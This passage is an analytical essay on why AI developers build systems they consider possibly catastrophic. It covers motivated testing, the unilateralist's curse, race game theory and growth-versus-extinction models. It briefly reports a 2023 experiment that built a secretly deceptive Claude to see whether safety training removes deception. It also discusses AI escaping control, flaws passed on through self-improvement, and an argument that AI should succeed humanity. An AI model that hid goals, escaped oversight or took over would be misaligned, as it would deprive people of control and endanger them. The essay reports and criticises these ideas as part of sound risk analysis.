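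The same habit can weaken a safety test that is run honestly. Suppose a test catches a dangerous model 80 per cent of the time, so that such a model has a 20 per cent chance of passing a single run. A manager who is keen to launch accepts a pass at once, but whenever the model fails, she suspects a fault in the test and orders another run, up to three runs in all. If the runs are independent, a dangerous model now has a 49 per cent chance of passing (1 − 0.8³). She has not falsified anything, and each rerun may have seemed sensible to her because tests do sometimes have faults, but she was wrong to look for faults only when she disliked the result.

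This complicates the legal distinction between recklessness and negligence. A manager who persuades herself that a risk is small may become negligent rather than reckless, even though her conduct has not changed. If she avoided a test because she suspected it would show a larger risk, the case is closer to recklessness.

Someone who admits that a risk is large can still avoid feeling responsible for it. The psychologist Albert Bandura called this "moral disengagement". He described eight ways people suspend their moral standards, including appealing to a worthy purpose, comparing their conduct with something worse, giving it a milder name, shifting responsibility to an authority and spreading it across a group. In a 1975 experiment, Bandura and two colleagues asked students to punish other people's mistakes with what the students believed were electric shocks. The students chose stronger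 shocks when they thought they shared responsibility, with the machine averaging several people's settings, than when they alone determined the shock. At an AI company, an engineer may assume the safety team will catch a problem, while the safety team assumes the chief executive has accepted it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who believe that superhuman AI would kill everyone, discuss developers' psychology in *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They quote Elon Musk, who said in June 2025 that he had been "dragging my feet" on AI until he realised that "it's happening whether I do it or not". This fits the pattern of moral disengagement because it makes his own decision seem to matter less, but it could also be true. Bandura's list helps identify arguments that people have a motive to accept. Such arguments need more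 scrutiny, but the motive does not make them wrong.

A whole profession can reassure itself by comparing its record with others. Yudkowsky and Soares quote an account by David Hyman and Charles Silver of deaths under anaesthesia. For more than two decades from the 1950s, the death rate stayed between 1 and 10 per 10,000 procedures, over a hundred times the later rate. Hyman and Silver thought that anaesthetists had grown used to a rate that was excellent by health care standards, and came to see each death as unavoidable. The anaesthetists had plenty of information, since researchers studied the safety of anaesthesia extensively in those years.

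Yudkowsky and Soares also mention Thomas Midgley, the engineer behind leaded petrol. They say he gave himself lead poisoning with the lead he insisted was safe, and include him among scientists who "deluded themselves into thinking that something dangerous was safe". The historical evidence that he poisoned himself is stronger than the evidence that he deluded himself. At General Motors in 1921, Midgley found that a little tetraethyl lead stopped engines from knocking. By early 1923 he was ill from lead and left for Florida to recover. In October 1924 five workers died and dozens more fell ill after exposure to the compound at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey. Midgley, by then an executive of the company that sold it, called reporters together, washed his hands in the fluid and breathed its vapour for about a minute. He told them he could do this every day without harm.

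He can hardly have thought the concentrated fluid harmless, since it had already made him ill. He may have sincerely believed that it was safe for the public once diluted in petrol, or that careful handling would protect workers, and he had strong financial and professional reasons to believe both. Or he may have been putting on a show for the reporters, and if he knew he was misleading them about a serious danger, he was dishonest rather than deluded.

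The philosopher Stuart Armstrong also uses leaded petrol as an example in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2016). He writes that governments in the 1920s were badly equipped to control pollution, so the designer should have been much more careful, because nobody else was likely to catch his mistakes. That is mostly right, although the US government did try. In May 1925 the Surgeon General held a conference on leaded petrol, and the manufacturer suspended sales while a committee investigated. The committee had only months to study a poison that builds up over years. It found no good grounds for a ban, and sales resumed.

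### The most optimistic developer decides

Midgley had a stake in the answer, but Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) showed in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that a group can take too many risks even if nobody in it is selfish or biased. They considered projects that affect everyone and that any member of the group can start alone. In 1859, for instance, many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia, and only one of them had to think it a good idea. Thomas Austin, a wealthy landowner, decided that a few would "do little harm" and released a dozen or two, whose descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

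In their model, a project has a true value, which is negative if the project would do more harm than good. Nobody knows this value. Each developer makes an estimate equal to the true value plus a random error, and goes ahead if the estimate is above zero. Suppose the true value is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. A developer will wrongly go ahead if its error is greater than +1, which has a probability of about 16 per cent.

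If the errors are independent, the chance that all of *N* developers hold back is 0.84 multiplied by itself *N* times. The chance that at least one goes ahead is therefore

1 − (1 − 0.16)^*N*.

This comes to 58 per cent for five developers and 82 per cent for ten, using the unrounded probability. The figure rises even though no developer becomes less careful, because the decision depends on the highest estimate, and the highest of ten estimates is usually further above the truth than the highest of five. The problem resembles the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the winning bidder is often the one who overestimated the item's value most.

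The assumption that developers' errors are independent matters a great deal. Frontier developers read the same papers, use similar tests and hire each other's staff, so if one overlooks a danger, others probably will too. In an extension of the model, half of the variance in each developer's error comes from a shared cause, so any two developers' errors have a correlation of 0.5.

| Errors | At least one of five goes ahead | At least one of ten goes ahead | A majority of five wants to go ahead |
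|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 58% | 82% | 3% |
| Half shared | 41% | 54% | 11% |
| Fully shared | 16% | 16% | 16% |

Developers who share all their errors act like a single developer, so adding more of them makes no difference. Shared errors weaken the curse, but they also make voting, the obvious remedy, less effective. If five developers with independent errors voted and respected the result, they would wrongly approve the project 3 per cent of the time. With half-shared errors, this rises to 11 per cent, because the same oversight may mislead several voters at once.

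The table also assumes that developers' estimates are correct on average. In *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013), an earlier version of the paper, Bostrom and colleagues noted that optimism bias would add to the danger, but regarded it as a separate problem. If each developer's estimate is half a point too high on average and the errors are otherwise independent, the chance that a given developer goes ahead rises from 16 to 31 per cent, and the chance that at least one of five does so from 58 to 84 per cent.

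Bostrom and colleagues also asked how a well-meaning developer could allow for the curse without talking to the others. Being the only one that wants to go ahead is some evidence that a developer has overestimated the project. They assumed that the true values of possible projects and the errors in developers' estimates both follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. If only one developer could start the project, it should go ahead if its estimate is above zero. If two developers could start it, each should go ahead only if its estimate is at least 0.54, and if four could, only if it is at least about 1. In practice nobody can measure the value of an AI model this precisely, so Bostrom and colleagues suggested simpler rules, such as obeying existing institutions or taking a vote. In 1974, for example, American microbiologists agreed to pause research on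 recombinant DNA (genetic material combined from different organisms). The pause lasted until February 1975, when a conference at Asilomar, California, led to guidelines for continuing the research.

Unlike the developers in the model, real developers have private reasons to go ahead, including the fear that a rival will do so first, which makes the model too optimistic. The model also assumes that a project's value is the same whoever carries it out, and developers who consider themselves unusually careful would disagree. Anthropic could say that a powerful AI system is less dangerous in its hands than in a rival's. If that is true, other developers' decisions to hold back are weaker evidence that Anthropic should do the same. But overconfidence can distort a company's belief that it is the exception.

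### The case for overconfident people

Society may benefit from people who underestimate their chances of failure. In *Are Overconfident CEOs Better Innovators?* (2012), David Hirshleifer, Angie Low and Siew Hong Teoh used measures of overconfidence much like Malmendier and Tate's. They found that companies run by overconfident chief executives spent more on research, obtained more patents and received more citations to those patents. These companies also produced more innovation per dollar of research spending, but only in innovative industries, and AI is plainly one. A more realistic founder might have built a safer company, or might never have started one. Malmendier and Tate found no such benefit in acquisitions, but they allow that overconfidence may create value elsewhere, for instance by encouraging people to become entrepreneurs.

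Patents and citations measure what a company discovers but leave out any harm to outsiders, so we cannot tell from the 2012 study whether the extra innovation was worth the extra risk. None of these studies tested AI developers. Camerer and Lovallo's participants played for small sums, while the executives in the other two studies mostly ran established companies whose failures cost investors money. The results make it likely that some AI executives are overconfident, since success and intelligence evidently did not protect the people in these studies, but they are not evidence that any particular executive has misjudged a particular risk.

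The unilateralist's curse faces a similar objection. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an internet forum post, argues that people who defied the majority have usually done the world good. Its examples include Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands, and Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery. Bostrom and colleagues concede much of this, but reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier societies may have been so hostile to independent action that the curse was a useful correction. Scientists now win prizes for being first, so they may need less encouragement to act alone.

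Armstrong's answer is more useful because it distinguishes cases where over-optimism does little harm from cases where it is dangerous. A chemist who is too hopeful about a new drug does little harm, since many later stages of testing exist to find its side effects. Markets likewise gain from entrepreneurs who pursue ideas that most people think worthless, because the failures mostly hurt the entrepreneurs and their investors. Over-optimism becomes dangerous where nobody can correct it, and Armstrong lists rare disasters, badly regulated fields and new technologies. He thought that the AI of 2016 did not yet fit any of these categories, but that future AI would fit all three.

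## Why build something you believe could be catastrophic?

Overconfidence does little to explain why people keep building something they say is enormously dangerous. On 9 September 2026 Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, wrote on X, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade," as quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. The "we" applies only to the belief that extinction is possible. The estimate is Hubinger's own, and Anthropic has not officially adopted it, as Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* pointed out. He later said he thought the risk from current models was low.

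Other leaders have described slightly different outcomes. Amodei told an Axios conference in September 2025 that there was a 25 per cent chance of things going "really, really badly", which could include disasters short of extinction. Musk said in 2024 that AI had perhaps a 10 or 20 per cent chance of ending humanity. Hassabis told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2025 that he had no number for the risk, but that it was above zero and probably not negligible.

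Altman wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Yudkowsky and Soares quote the passage in *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, another part of their book's online supplement. They object that when Altman listed his concerns for Congress in 2023, he included privacy and disinformation but left out this threat. He did tell the senators that his worst fear was that the industry would do significant harm to the world.

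These estimates are personal judgements, since there are no past AI catastrophes to count, but they are very high by the standards of other industries. A 10 per cent risk over a decade is about 1 per cent a year. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's benchmark for serious damage to a reactor's core is 1 in 10,000 a year, and most such accidents would kill few people or none.

Some critics think the warnings are a sales technique. In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He meant that Anthropic was frightening officials into writing rules that would favour it. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged that Clark and Amodei were sincere.

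Yudkowsky and Soares reply that executives' motives can't settle how dangerous the technology is. If talking about extinction helps a company raise money, that is a reason to trust its executives less, but it doesn't change how a machine smarter than people would behave. They add that researchers with no company to promote gave the same warnings years before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. Likewise, Hubinger may be entirely honest, but his honesty isn't evidence that the risk is 10 per cent rather than 1 or 50.

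### The case for a careful developer

Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic the day before Hubinger's post, gave a hostile summary of his former colleagues' reasoning. He wrote that they understand the stakes but "believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves". A supporter would say that somebody is going to build very powerful AI whether or not any one company takes part, and that the result will depend partly on how careful the leading developer is. On this view, people who understand the danger should try to lead.

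Anthropic's founders also had a scientific reason to build advanced models. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* described a 2023 project in which Hubinger's team planned to make a version of Claude that would seem like an ordinary assistant but secretly aim to use the word "paperclip" as often as possible. The team wanted to know whether standard safety training would remove the deception. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, warned Hubinger not to assume the answer, because training might get rid of the deception as inefficient. Researchers need a fairly capable model for an experiment like this, but not necessarily the most capable one in the world or a company that sells it.

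Executives at OpenAI and Anthropic also hope that stronger models will work out how to make their successors safe, according to Fortune. If they are right, progress in capability is partly progress in safety, and stopping would slow both. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, recently expressed this hope but also called it risky to race towards models that build their own successors.

Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that if the world could effectively slow the technology down, this "would likely be a good thing" (quoted by the Internet Governance Project, 2026, which was sceptical of the idea). But Anthropic rejects slowing down alone. In February of that year, when it gave up its promise to pause unilaterally, Kaplan said that stopping while competitors pressed ahead "wouldn't actually help anyone" (Fortune, 2026).

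### When does entering the race reduce the risk?

Suppose that the chance of disaster is 20 per cent if one of the existing developers leads, and 10 per cent if a new, more careful company does. The new company has a 30 per cent chance of taking the lead. But its entry also adds *x* percentage points of risk whoever leads, for instance because rivals hurry to keep up. If the company enters, the total risk is

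0.30 × 10% + 0.70 × 20% + *x* = 17% + *x*.

Without the new company, the risk would have been 20 per cent, so its entry helps only if *x* is below 3 percentage points. More generally, entry helps only if the chance of leading multiplied by the reduction in risk is greater than *x*.

The company's advantage in safety is 10 points, but it gets that advantage only if it leads, so less than a third of it is available to offset the harm. The limit on *x* falls quickly if the founders have overrated themselves:

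| Chance that the new company leads | Risk if it leads | Entry helps only if *x* is below |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10% | 6 points |
| 30% | 10% | 3 points |
| 30% | 15% | 1.5 points |
| 10% | 10% | 1 point |
| 30% | 18% | 0.6 points |

A successful AI company can add to the risk when its discoveries leak to rivals or inspire them, and when its revenue attracts more investment to the whole field. It may also make AI development respectable. Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety, said in a video debate quoted by Albergotti that if Anthropic is building AI, "that makes it okay for anybody to build AI." Yudkowsky and Soares say that before OpenAI was founded, they told Musk and Altman that the plan seemed foolish and likely to increase the danger. They also say that before Amodei joined OpenAI, they advised him against scaling up AI models.

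But *x* could also be negative, because a careful company might invent safety methods that others copy, or persuade lawmakers to regulate everyone. It might also hold back when a launch would speed up the race. Anthropic has said it did this in 2022, when it had a chatbot ready and chose not to release it. OpenAI released ChatGPT a few months later and got the glory, as Futurism put it. The episode is evidence that Anthropic would give up an advantage for safety, at least when the company was small. It also suggests that one company's restraint may not delay the race by much.

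Each additional careful company reduces the risk by less. If a second newcomer is just as careful as the first and also has a 30 per cent chance of leading, some of that chance comes at the first newcomer's expense. If it takes the same proportion from everyone, its entry reduces the risk by only 2.1 percentage points, before counting the harm its entry does. This matters because OpenAI and Anthropic each began as the safer alternative to an earlier developer, and each time the newcomers had to be right about how careful their predecessors would be as well as how careful they would be themselves.

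A company that has already entered faces a different choice. Suppose that *x* was 5 points, and that 4 of those are now permanent because rivals have learned what the company knows. Entering was a mistake, since it raised the risk from 20 to 22 per cent. But leaving now would remove only 1 point of added risk and lose the 3-point benefit, so the risk would rise to 24 per cent. Kaplan's remark about stopping alone concerns this later choice, so he could be right even if founding Anthropic was a mistake.

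The example also assumes that someone will build the technology. If governments could halt or slow all developers, the risk from staying out would be much lower than 20 per cent, and a company that opposed such a halt could not use the argument in its defence. No one can estimate *x* to within 3 points, either, when the developers' estimates of the whole risk range from "above zero" to 25 per cent. The calculation shows how much Anthropic's founders had to assume, but not whether they were right, and they had the most to gain from those assumptions. According to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), each of the seven co-founders holds a stake worth more than $20 billion.

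### The MisAnthropic Statement and the prospectus

*The MisAnthropic Statement*, which the Center for AI Safety published on 18 November 2026, rejects Anthropic's reasoning. It accuses Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI that, by the company's own account, could escape human control and concentrate power. It also accuses the company of using "safety branding" to attract investors, employees and the public while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation". The signatories conclude that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". Constantin reported that Hendrycks, the centre's director, described the danger as a company that "convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good".

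The statement had at least 80 signatories at launch, according to The National, and more than 1,000 later, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*. They include the economist Oliver Hart and the physicist Sheldon Glashow, both Nobel laureates, and the computer scientist Judea Pearl. But the signatories disagree about the danger. Soares thinks superhuman AI would kill everyone, while Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, presumably does not. The psychologist Gary Marcus, another signatory, had called Anthropic's June warning about self-improvement a "bait and switch" because he thought the company had shown only faster coding under human control. The breadth of the coalition is therefore good evidence that people of many opinions distrust Anthropic, but weak evidence about how much risk the company is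 creating.

Anthropic's prospectus for investors supports part of the charge. According to Mint, it describes a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps to build the next, which may give Anthropic a competitive advantage. The Center for AI Safety quotes Anthropic's claim that its faster development is "strengthening our leadership position". In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi interprets recursive self-improvement as the core business plan and reports that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it.

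In the same document, Anthropic warned investors that models could pass on their flaws to later models through this process, and that these flaws would be "difficult to detect or remediate", CBS News reported. It also said there could be "no assurance" that its safeguards would be adequate. David Hsu, who teaches entrepreneurship at the Wharton School, told CBS News that Anthropic wanted investors to pay for "a race to more autonomous AI" even though it admitted that safety might fall behind.

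A developer can warn about a dangerous technology and still build it without contradicting itself, if building it carefully really is the safer course. The prospectus is a bigger problem for Anthropic. If Claude speeds up its own development and competitors have to respond in kind, the company may be adding to the risk it was founded to reduce, though how much is unknown. The Center for AI Safety says that Anthropic has advanced self-improvement more aggressively than any other company, but rivals are trying too. In their introduction, the signatories say that "Anthropic and its rivals" are racing, and explain that they singled out Anthropic because it alone presents itself as a safety company. That is a fair reason to accuse Anthropic of hypocrisy, but not to think that OpenAI, Google, Meta or SpaceX's AI division is safer.

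Amodei came closest to giving Anthropic's answer on the morning the shares began trading. He said that AI would go very differently if developers were "obsessed with safety" than if they paid it little attention, and that this obsession had been in Anthropic's "DNA from the start" (NPR). He could believe this and still be wrong about self-improvement, which he did not address in the remarks NPR quoted.

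### How much risk is growth worth?

Developers also justify the risk by pointing to the benefits AI could bring. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asked how long a society should keep using a technology that makes everyone richer but might kill them all.

In his simplest model, AI raises consumption by 10 per cent a year and carries a 1 per cent chance of extinction in each year of use. Society can stop at any time and keep what it has gained. Another year of growth adds to people's well-being, but it also puts at risk all the well-being they already have. As they grow richer, they have more to lose, and an extra dollar matters less to them. They should stop when the gain from growth no longer exceeds the expected loss, which is when

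*u*(*c*) / (*u*′(*c*) × *c*) = *g* / *δ*.

Here *c* is consumption per person, *u*(*c*) is the well-being it provides, and *u*′(*c*) is the extra well-being from one more unit of consumption. The growth rate is *g* and the yearly extinction risk is *δ*. The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years' worth of consumption. Jones estimated it at about 6 in the United States today. The right side is 10 per cent divided by 1 per cent, or 10. So people should start using AI, and stop when they are so rich that a year of life is worth ten years' consumption.

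How long Jones's society keeps using AI depends on how quickly the benefit of extra wealth fades. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, the society uses AI for 40 years, becomes about 55 times richer, and accepts a total extinction risk of about 33 per cent. If the benefit fades somewhat faster (a coefficient of relative risk aversion of 2 rather than 1), it stops after about four and a half years, when it is 57 per cent richer and has run a total risk of about 4 per cent. Even unlimited wealth would then raise well-being by only a sixth, so it could never justify a single gamble with more than about a 14 per cent chance of extinction.

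The yearly risk matters just as much. If it is 2 per cent instead of 1, the right side of the equation falls to 5. That is already below 6, so the best choice in the model changes from forty years of AI to none. Nobody knows whether the true figure is 1 per cent, 2 per cent or a tenth of either.

Jones found that the answer also changes a lot if AI helps people live longer, because extra consumption loses its value much faster than extra years of life. If a person faces a constant 1 per cent chance of dying each year, her life expectancy is 100 years, and halving that chance would double it. If she cared only about her life expectancy, she would accept up to a 50 per cent risk of immediate death in exchange for that doubling. Most people would presumably refuse, because they value the next few decades more than the distant future, and because they care about their children and humanity's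 survival.

Jones modelled a society that shares both the gains and the danger of AI. A company that owns the technology keeps more of the gains than most people get, so it might rationally keep pursuing it for longer than that society would.

### Delay and people now alive

The philosopher Nick Bostrom took the argument about longer lives much further in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), considering only people alive now. They will all die eventually without some great advance in medicine, so he compared developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, rather than to Russian roulette.

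People alive today can expect to live about 40 more years on average. Bostrom supposed that a safe superintelligence would lower everyone's yearly risk of death to that of a healthy young adult in a rich country, which would give a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only choice were to build it now or never, building it would raise people's life expectancy as long as the chance of catastrophe was below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 per cent.

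Developers could also build it later, which changes the answer considerably. Slightly under 1 per cent of the world's population dies each year, and a delay deprives those people of their chance of a much longer life. Suppose the chance of success is now 80 per cent and the chance of catastrophe is 20 per cent. On a simplified version of Bostrom's reasoning, waiting a year is worthwhile if it raises the chance of success by more than about 0.8 percentage points, which is 1 per cent of its present value. So even people who care only about their own lifespan should want a pause whenever safety research is improving the odds faster than that. Bostrom concluded that under many assumptions it is best to move quickly until the technology is nearly ready, and then to pause briefly before fully deploying it. He also warned that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

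In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom considered everyone who might ever live and reached nearly the opposite view. Far more people could live in the future than are alive now, so on a utilitarian view (one that adds up everyone's well-being), reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. The two papers are consistent because they count different people. A developer who cites the benefits to the sick and the old has to explain why future generations count for less, or why delay would endanger those generations too.

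For some developers, the harm from delay is personal. Amodei told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz in 2025 that his father had died of an illness that became much more treatable a few years later. He said it made him angry when people called him a doomer, because he understood the benefits of AI. But a developer who gambles on getting those benefits sooner also risks the lives of eight billion people. Unlike a patient offered surgery, they can't refuse, and many of them would rather keep the 40 years they have left than take the risk.

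### The view that AI should succeed humanity

Most of these arguments treat human extinction as the worst outcome. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for his work on reinforcement learning, disagrees that people must stay in charge. In his 2023 talk *AI Succession*, he argued that machines will inevitably become more intelligent and powerful than people, and that people should prepare for this rather than resist it. He quoted the roboticist Hans Moravec, who thought of such machines as humanity's "mind children".

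If a worthy successor carries on what people value, its taking over might be no more tragic than one generation giving way to the next. Someone who believed this would see much less risk in advanced AI than Hubinger does, even if they agreed about what was likely to happen. But the argument does not show that the successor would be worthy. A machine could be extremely capable and have no experiences, or pursue something that nobody would think worth having. Parents also do not normally expect their children to kill them, and a takeover would not be good merely because it was inevitable.

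Musk has said many times that Larry Page, Google's co-founder, called him a "speciesist" for favouring people over digital minds, and that he started OpenAI partly because of this quarrel. In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark described a similar argument between the two men at a party. Page does not appear to have given his own version in public. One remark at a party, reported mostly by a man who later competed with Google, is poor evidence of how Google makes decisions. Sutton's talk is much clearer, but he is an academic and doesn't run a frontier developer.

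### Joseph Rotblat and a reason that disappeared

A developer that joins a race for a good reason should stop if the reason goes away. The history of the atomic bomb suggests that this is hard. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the Manhattan Project at Los Alamos in early 1944. He disliked the idea of the bomb, but feared that Germany would build one first and thought that only the threat of retaliation could stop Hitler from using it. Late that year his superior, James Chadwick, told him that intelligence reports showed the Germans had given up on the bomb. Rotblat asked to leave and was gone by Christmas.

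Hardly anyone besides Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project. In *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985), he recalled asking his colleagues why they stayed. Most often they cited scientific curiosity. They wanted to find out whether the calculations were right, and thought the debate about using the bomb could wait until afterwards. Others hoped the bomb would save American lives in the war against Japan, and a few worried about their careers. Germany surrendered in May 1945, about ten weeks before the first test.

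The war with Japan gave the Manhattan Project a new purpose, so there was still a reason to continue. But work did not pause for anyone to decide whether that reason was good enough. Rotblat was also writing forty years later, about colleagues who, unlike him, had stayed.

Altman's original reason for starting OpenAI was to have someone other than Google build advanced AI first. OpenAI's charter at least gives a condition for ending the race, since it promises to stop competing with a careful project that is close to success. The case for Anthropic also depends on its rivals being less careful. If the rivals' risk in the earlier example fell from 20 to 12 per cent, the benefit of a careful newcomer would shrink from 3 percentage points to 0.6.

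A company would find it much harder to act on such news than Rotblat did, since he only had to resign and sail to England. The Wall Street Journal, in a report quoted by thezvi, said Anthropic had committed to spend about $450 billion on cloud computing over the next seven to ten years. Anthropic can't cancel most of these contracts, so it would have to keep paying for the computers even if it stopped training new models.

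## How does competition lead developers to accept more risk?

A company that stays in the race must decide how careful to be, and its best choice depends partly on what it expects its rivals to do. A race dynamic is a situation in which each developer accepts more risk because it fears that a rival will get there first. Economists study this with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Their models leave out almost everything about real companies, so they can't measure the danger, but they can help identify which conditions are enough to cause a race.

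### A game with two developers

Suppose two developers want to build the same powerful AI system. Each decides once, without knowing the other's decision, whether to be careful or hasty. Each values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0, and a safe win by its rival at *v*, which is somewhere in between. The less a developer minds its rival winning safely, the higher its *v*.

If both developers are careful or both are hasty, they have equal chances of winning, but a hasty developer beats a careful one 90 per cent of the time. The winner's system causes a disaster 5 per cent of the time if the winner was careful and 25 per cent of the time if it was hasty.

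A careful developer with a careful rival therefore has an expected payoff of 0.95 × (½ + ½*v*). If it switches to haste, it wins 90 per cent of the time and its system is safe in 75 per cent of those wins, so its expected payoff is 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.95 × *v*. The other two cases work the same way.

| This developer | Its rival | Expected value | At *v* = 0.2 | At *v* = 0.7 | Chance of disaster |
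|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 0.475 + 0.475*v* | 0.57 | 0.81 | 5% |
| Hasty | Careful | 0.675 + 0.095*v* | 0.69 | 0.74 | 23% |
| Careful | Hasty | 0.095 + 0.675*v* | 0.23 | 0.57 | 23% |
| Hasty | Hasty | 0.375 + 0.375*v* | 0.45 | 0.64 | 25% |

At *v* = 0.2, a developer does better by choosing haste, whether its rival is careful (0.69 instead of 0.57) or hasty (0.45 instead of 0.23). Both developers therefore choose haste and get 0.45 each, although each would have got 0.57 if both had been careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it arises whenever *v* is below about 0.53.

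When *v* is between 0.53 and 0.93, each developer prefers to be careful only if the other is careful too, so the outcome depends on trust. At *v* = 0.7, a developer does better by being careful if it thinks the chance that its rival will be careful is above 51 per cent. That threshold is 78 per cent at *v* = 0.6 and only 7 per cent at *v* = 0.9. Above 0.93, being careful is the better choice whatever the rival does. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a forum post by a philosophy teacher, disputes the usual comparison and lets readers enter their own estimates of the chance of catastrophe. In this game, too, whether the developers face a prisoner's dilemma depends on the numbers.

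Neither developer likes risk. Both know exactly how dangerous haste is, so overconfidence doesn't explain their haste. At any *v* in the table, both would sign a binding agreement to be careful. Hostility alone is enough to make them hasty when *v* is low, and distrust is enough when *v* is in the middle range.

The last column helps in judging blame. If both developers start out careful, the first to become hasty raises the chance of disaster from 5 to 23 per cent, and the second adds only 2 points more. So Jared Kaplan's argument that Anthropic would help nobody by stopping alone is fairly strong for a company whose rivals are already hasty. It does not excuse the company that cut corners first, though in a real race each company is likely to claim that another one did.

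Developers may even race to build something that they would rather nobody built. Suppose that a world without the new system is worth 0.5 to each of them. At *v* = 0.2, each gets only 0.45 by racing. But a developer that drops out while the other carefully builds the system alone gets 0.95 × 0.2, or 0.19, so neither drops out. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn found a similar result in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), using a model where firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. Beyond a critical market size, the firms race even though they expect achieving AGI to leave them worse off. Splitting the same resources among more firms also makes things worse, because the firms spend more of the total on speed.

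### Racing to the Precipice

The best-known model of an AI race comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, with all values from 0 to a maximum *μ* equally likely, and chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

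As in the two-developer game, a team's own success is worth 1 and a disaster 0. A rival's success is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* is the "enmity" between teams, so an enmity of 0.8 corresponds to *v* = 0.2. The maximum capability *μ* determines how much skill counts compared with cutting corners. If *μ* is 1, a team that drops all its precautions gains as much as the full gap between the least and most capable teams possible. If *μ* is 4, it gains a quarter of that gap.

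Armstrong and colleagues looked for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. In the simplest case, no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team then lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is better than watching a rival win by *e* × *s*. But the team would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and those wins are now riskier, which costs it *ε*/*n*. The gain and the cost are equal when

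*s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*),

or the teams choose complete safety if this comes to 1 or more.

With two teams, an enmity of 0.8 and *μ* = 1, safety is 0.625, which means a 37.5 per cent chance of disaster. With five teams, that chance rises to 75 per cent. A team with many rivals rarely expects to win, so it has less to lose by making its own victory more dangerous.

What the teams know about each other also matters. Armstrong and colleagues solved the model again for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that know everyone's. With an enmity of 0.8, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

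| What each team knows | 2 teams, *μ* = 1 | 5 teams, *μ* = 1 | 2 teams, *μ* = 4 | 5 teams, *μ* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 38% | 75% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 63% | 80% | 7% | 21% |
| Everyone's | 59% | 79% | 19% | 39% |

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that teams are safest when they don't know how capable they or their rivals are. A team that knows it is weak knows it can win only by taking risks. When everyone's capability is public, the danger comes from close races. Suppose the leading team is ahead by *Δ* and has chosen safety *s*. The second team can overtake it by dropping its own safety just below *s* − *Δ*, which gives it roughly an *s* − *Δ* chance of a success worth 1. If it stays behind, its expected value is *s* × (1 − *e*), where *e* is the enmity between the teams. The leader therefore lowers its safety to *s* = *Δ*/*e*, where the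 second team no longer gains by overtaking. With an enmity of 0.8, a lead of 0.4 gives a safety level of 0.5, and a lead half as large gives only 0.25.

Adding teams can make the race safer when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. In a larger field, the winner is more likely to be capable enough to win without taking risks. At *μ* = 10 and the same enmity, going from two teams to five cuts the chance of disaster from about 1 per cent to 0.2 per cent.

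These percentages are not forecasts. They are high partly because Armstrong and colleagues assumed that an AI built with no precautions would certainly cause a disaster and that every team could trade safety for speed at the same rate. It is also unclear which real organisations would count as teams. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries. But a programme with no prospect of winning puts little pressure on the leaders, and only a few companies work near the frontier.

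### Trust, laggards and truces

In both games, the developers have nothing to gain from being careful except a lower risk of disaster. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, asked what else might persuade them. All three worked at OpenAI at the time. They started from a table like the one for the two-developer game and identified five things that make a company more willing to be careful:

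- It is more confident that its rival will be careful too.
- It gains more when both are careful.
- It loses less if it is careful and the rival is not.
- It gains less by being hasty against a careful rival.
- It loses more when both are hasty.

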